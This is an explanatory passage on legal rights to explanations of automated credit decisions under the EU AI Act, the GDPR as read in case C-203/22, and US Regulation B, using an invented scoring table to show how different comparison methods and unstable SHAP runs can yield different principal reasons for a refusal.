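Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, significantly affects them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be robust, but it doesn't extend that requirement to the explanations people receive.

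In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted an older right, under the General Data Protection Regulation, in case C-203/22. A phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that saying how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. That sounds like a counterfactual explanation, but the court did not say which of the many possible ones to give.

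In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to tell refused applicants the actual reasons and not to leave out any principal reason. Barocas and colleagues report that lenders usually give no more than four. The official guidance suggests two ways to find them. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different main reasons:

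| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 28 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 15 | 26 |

Her largest shortfall is in payment history (15 points) when she is compared with people who barely passed, and in length of employment (16 points) when she is compared with all applicants. The guidance allows either comparison, so it does not presuppose a single correct list.

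Stability matters indirectly under these rules, because if two SHAP runs on the same decision give different lists of four reasons, at least one may have left out a principal reason. But after retraining, a lender has to give the new model's reasons even if they contradict the old ones. Reasons averaged over models the lender does not use would probably not count as the actual reasons.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a stricter duty. An institution that relies on one explanation would have to justify the assumptions that rule out the other explanations or, if it could not rule them out, show that its decision was justified under all of them. A lender whose good models all refuse an applicant for different reasons might meet that test, but it would have more difficulty if some of those models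 approved her.
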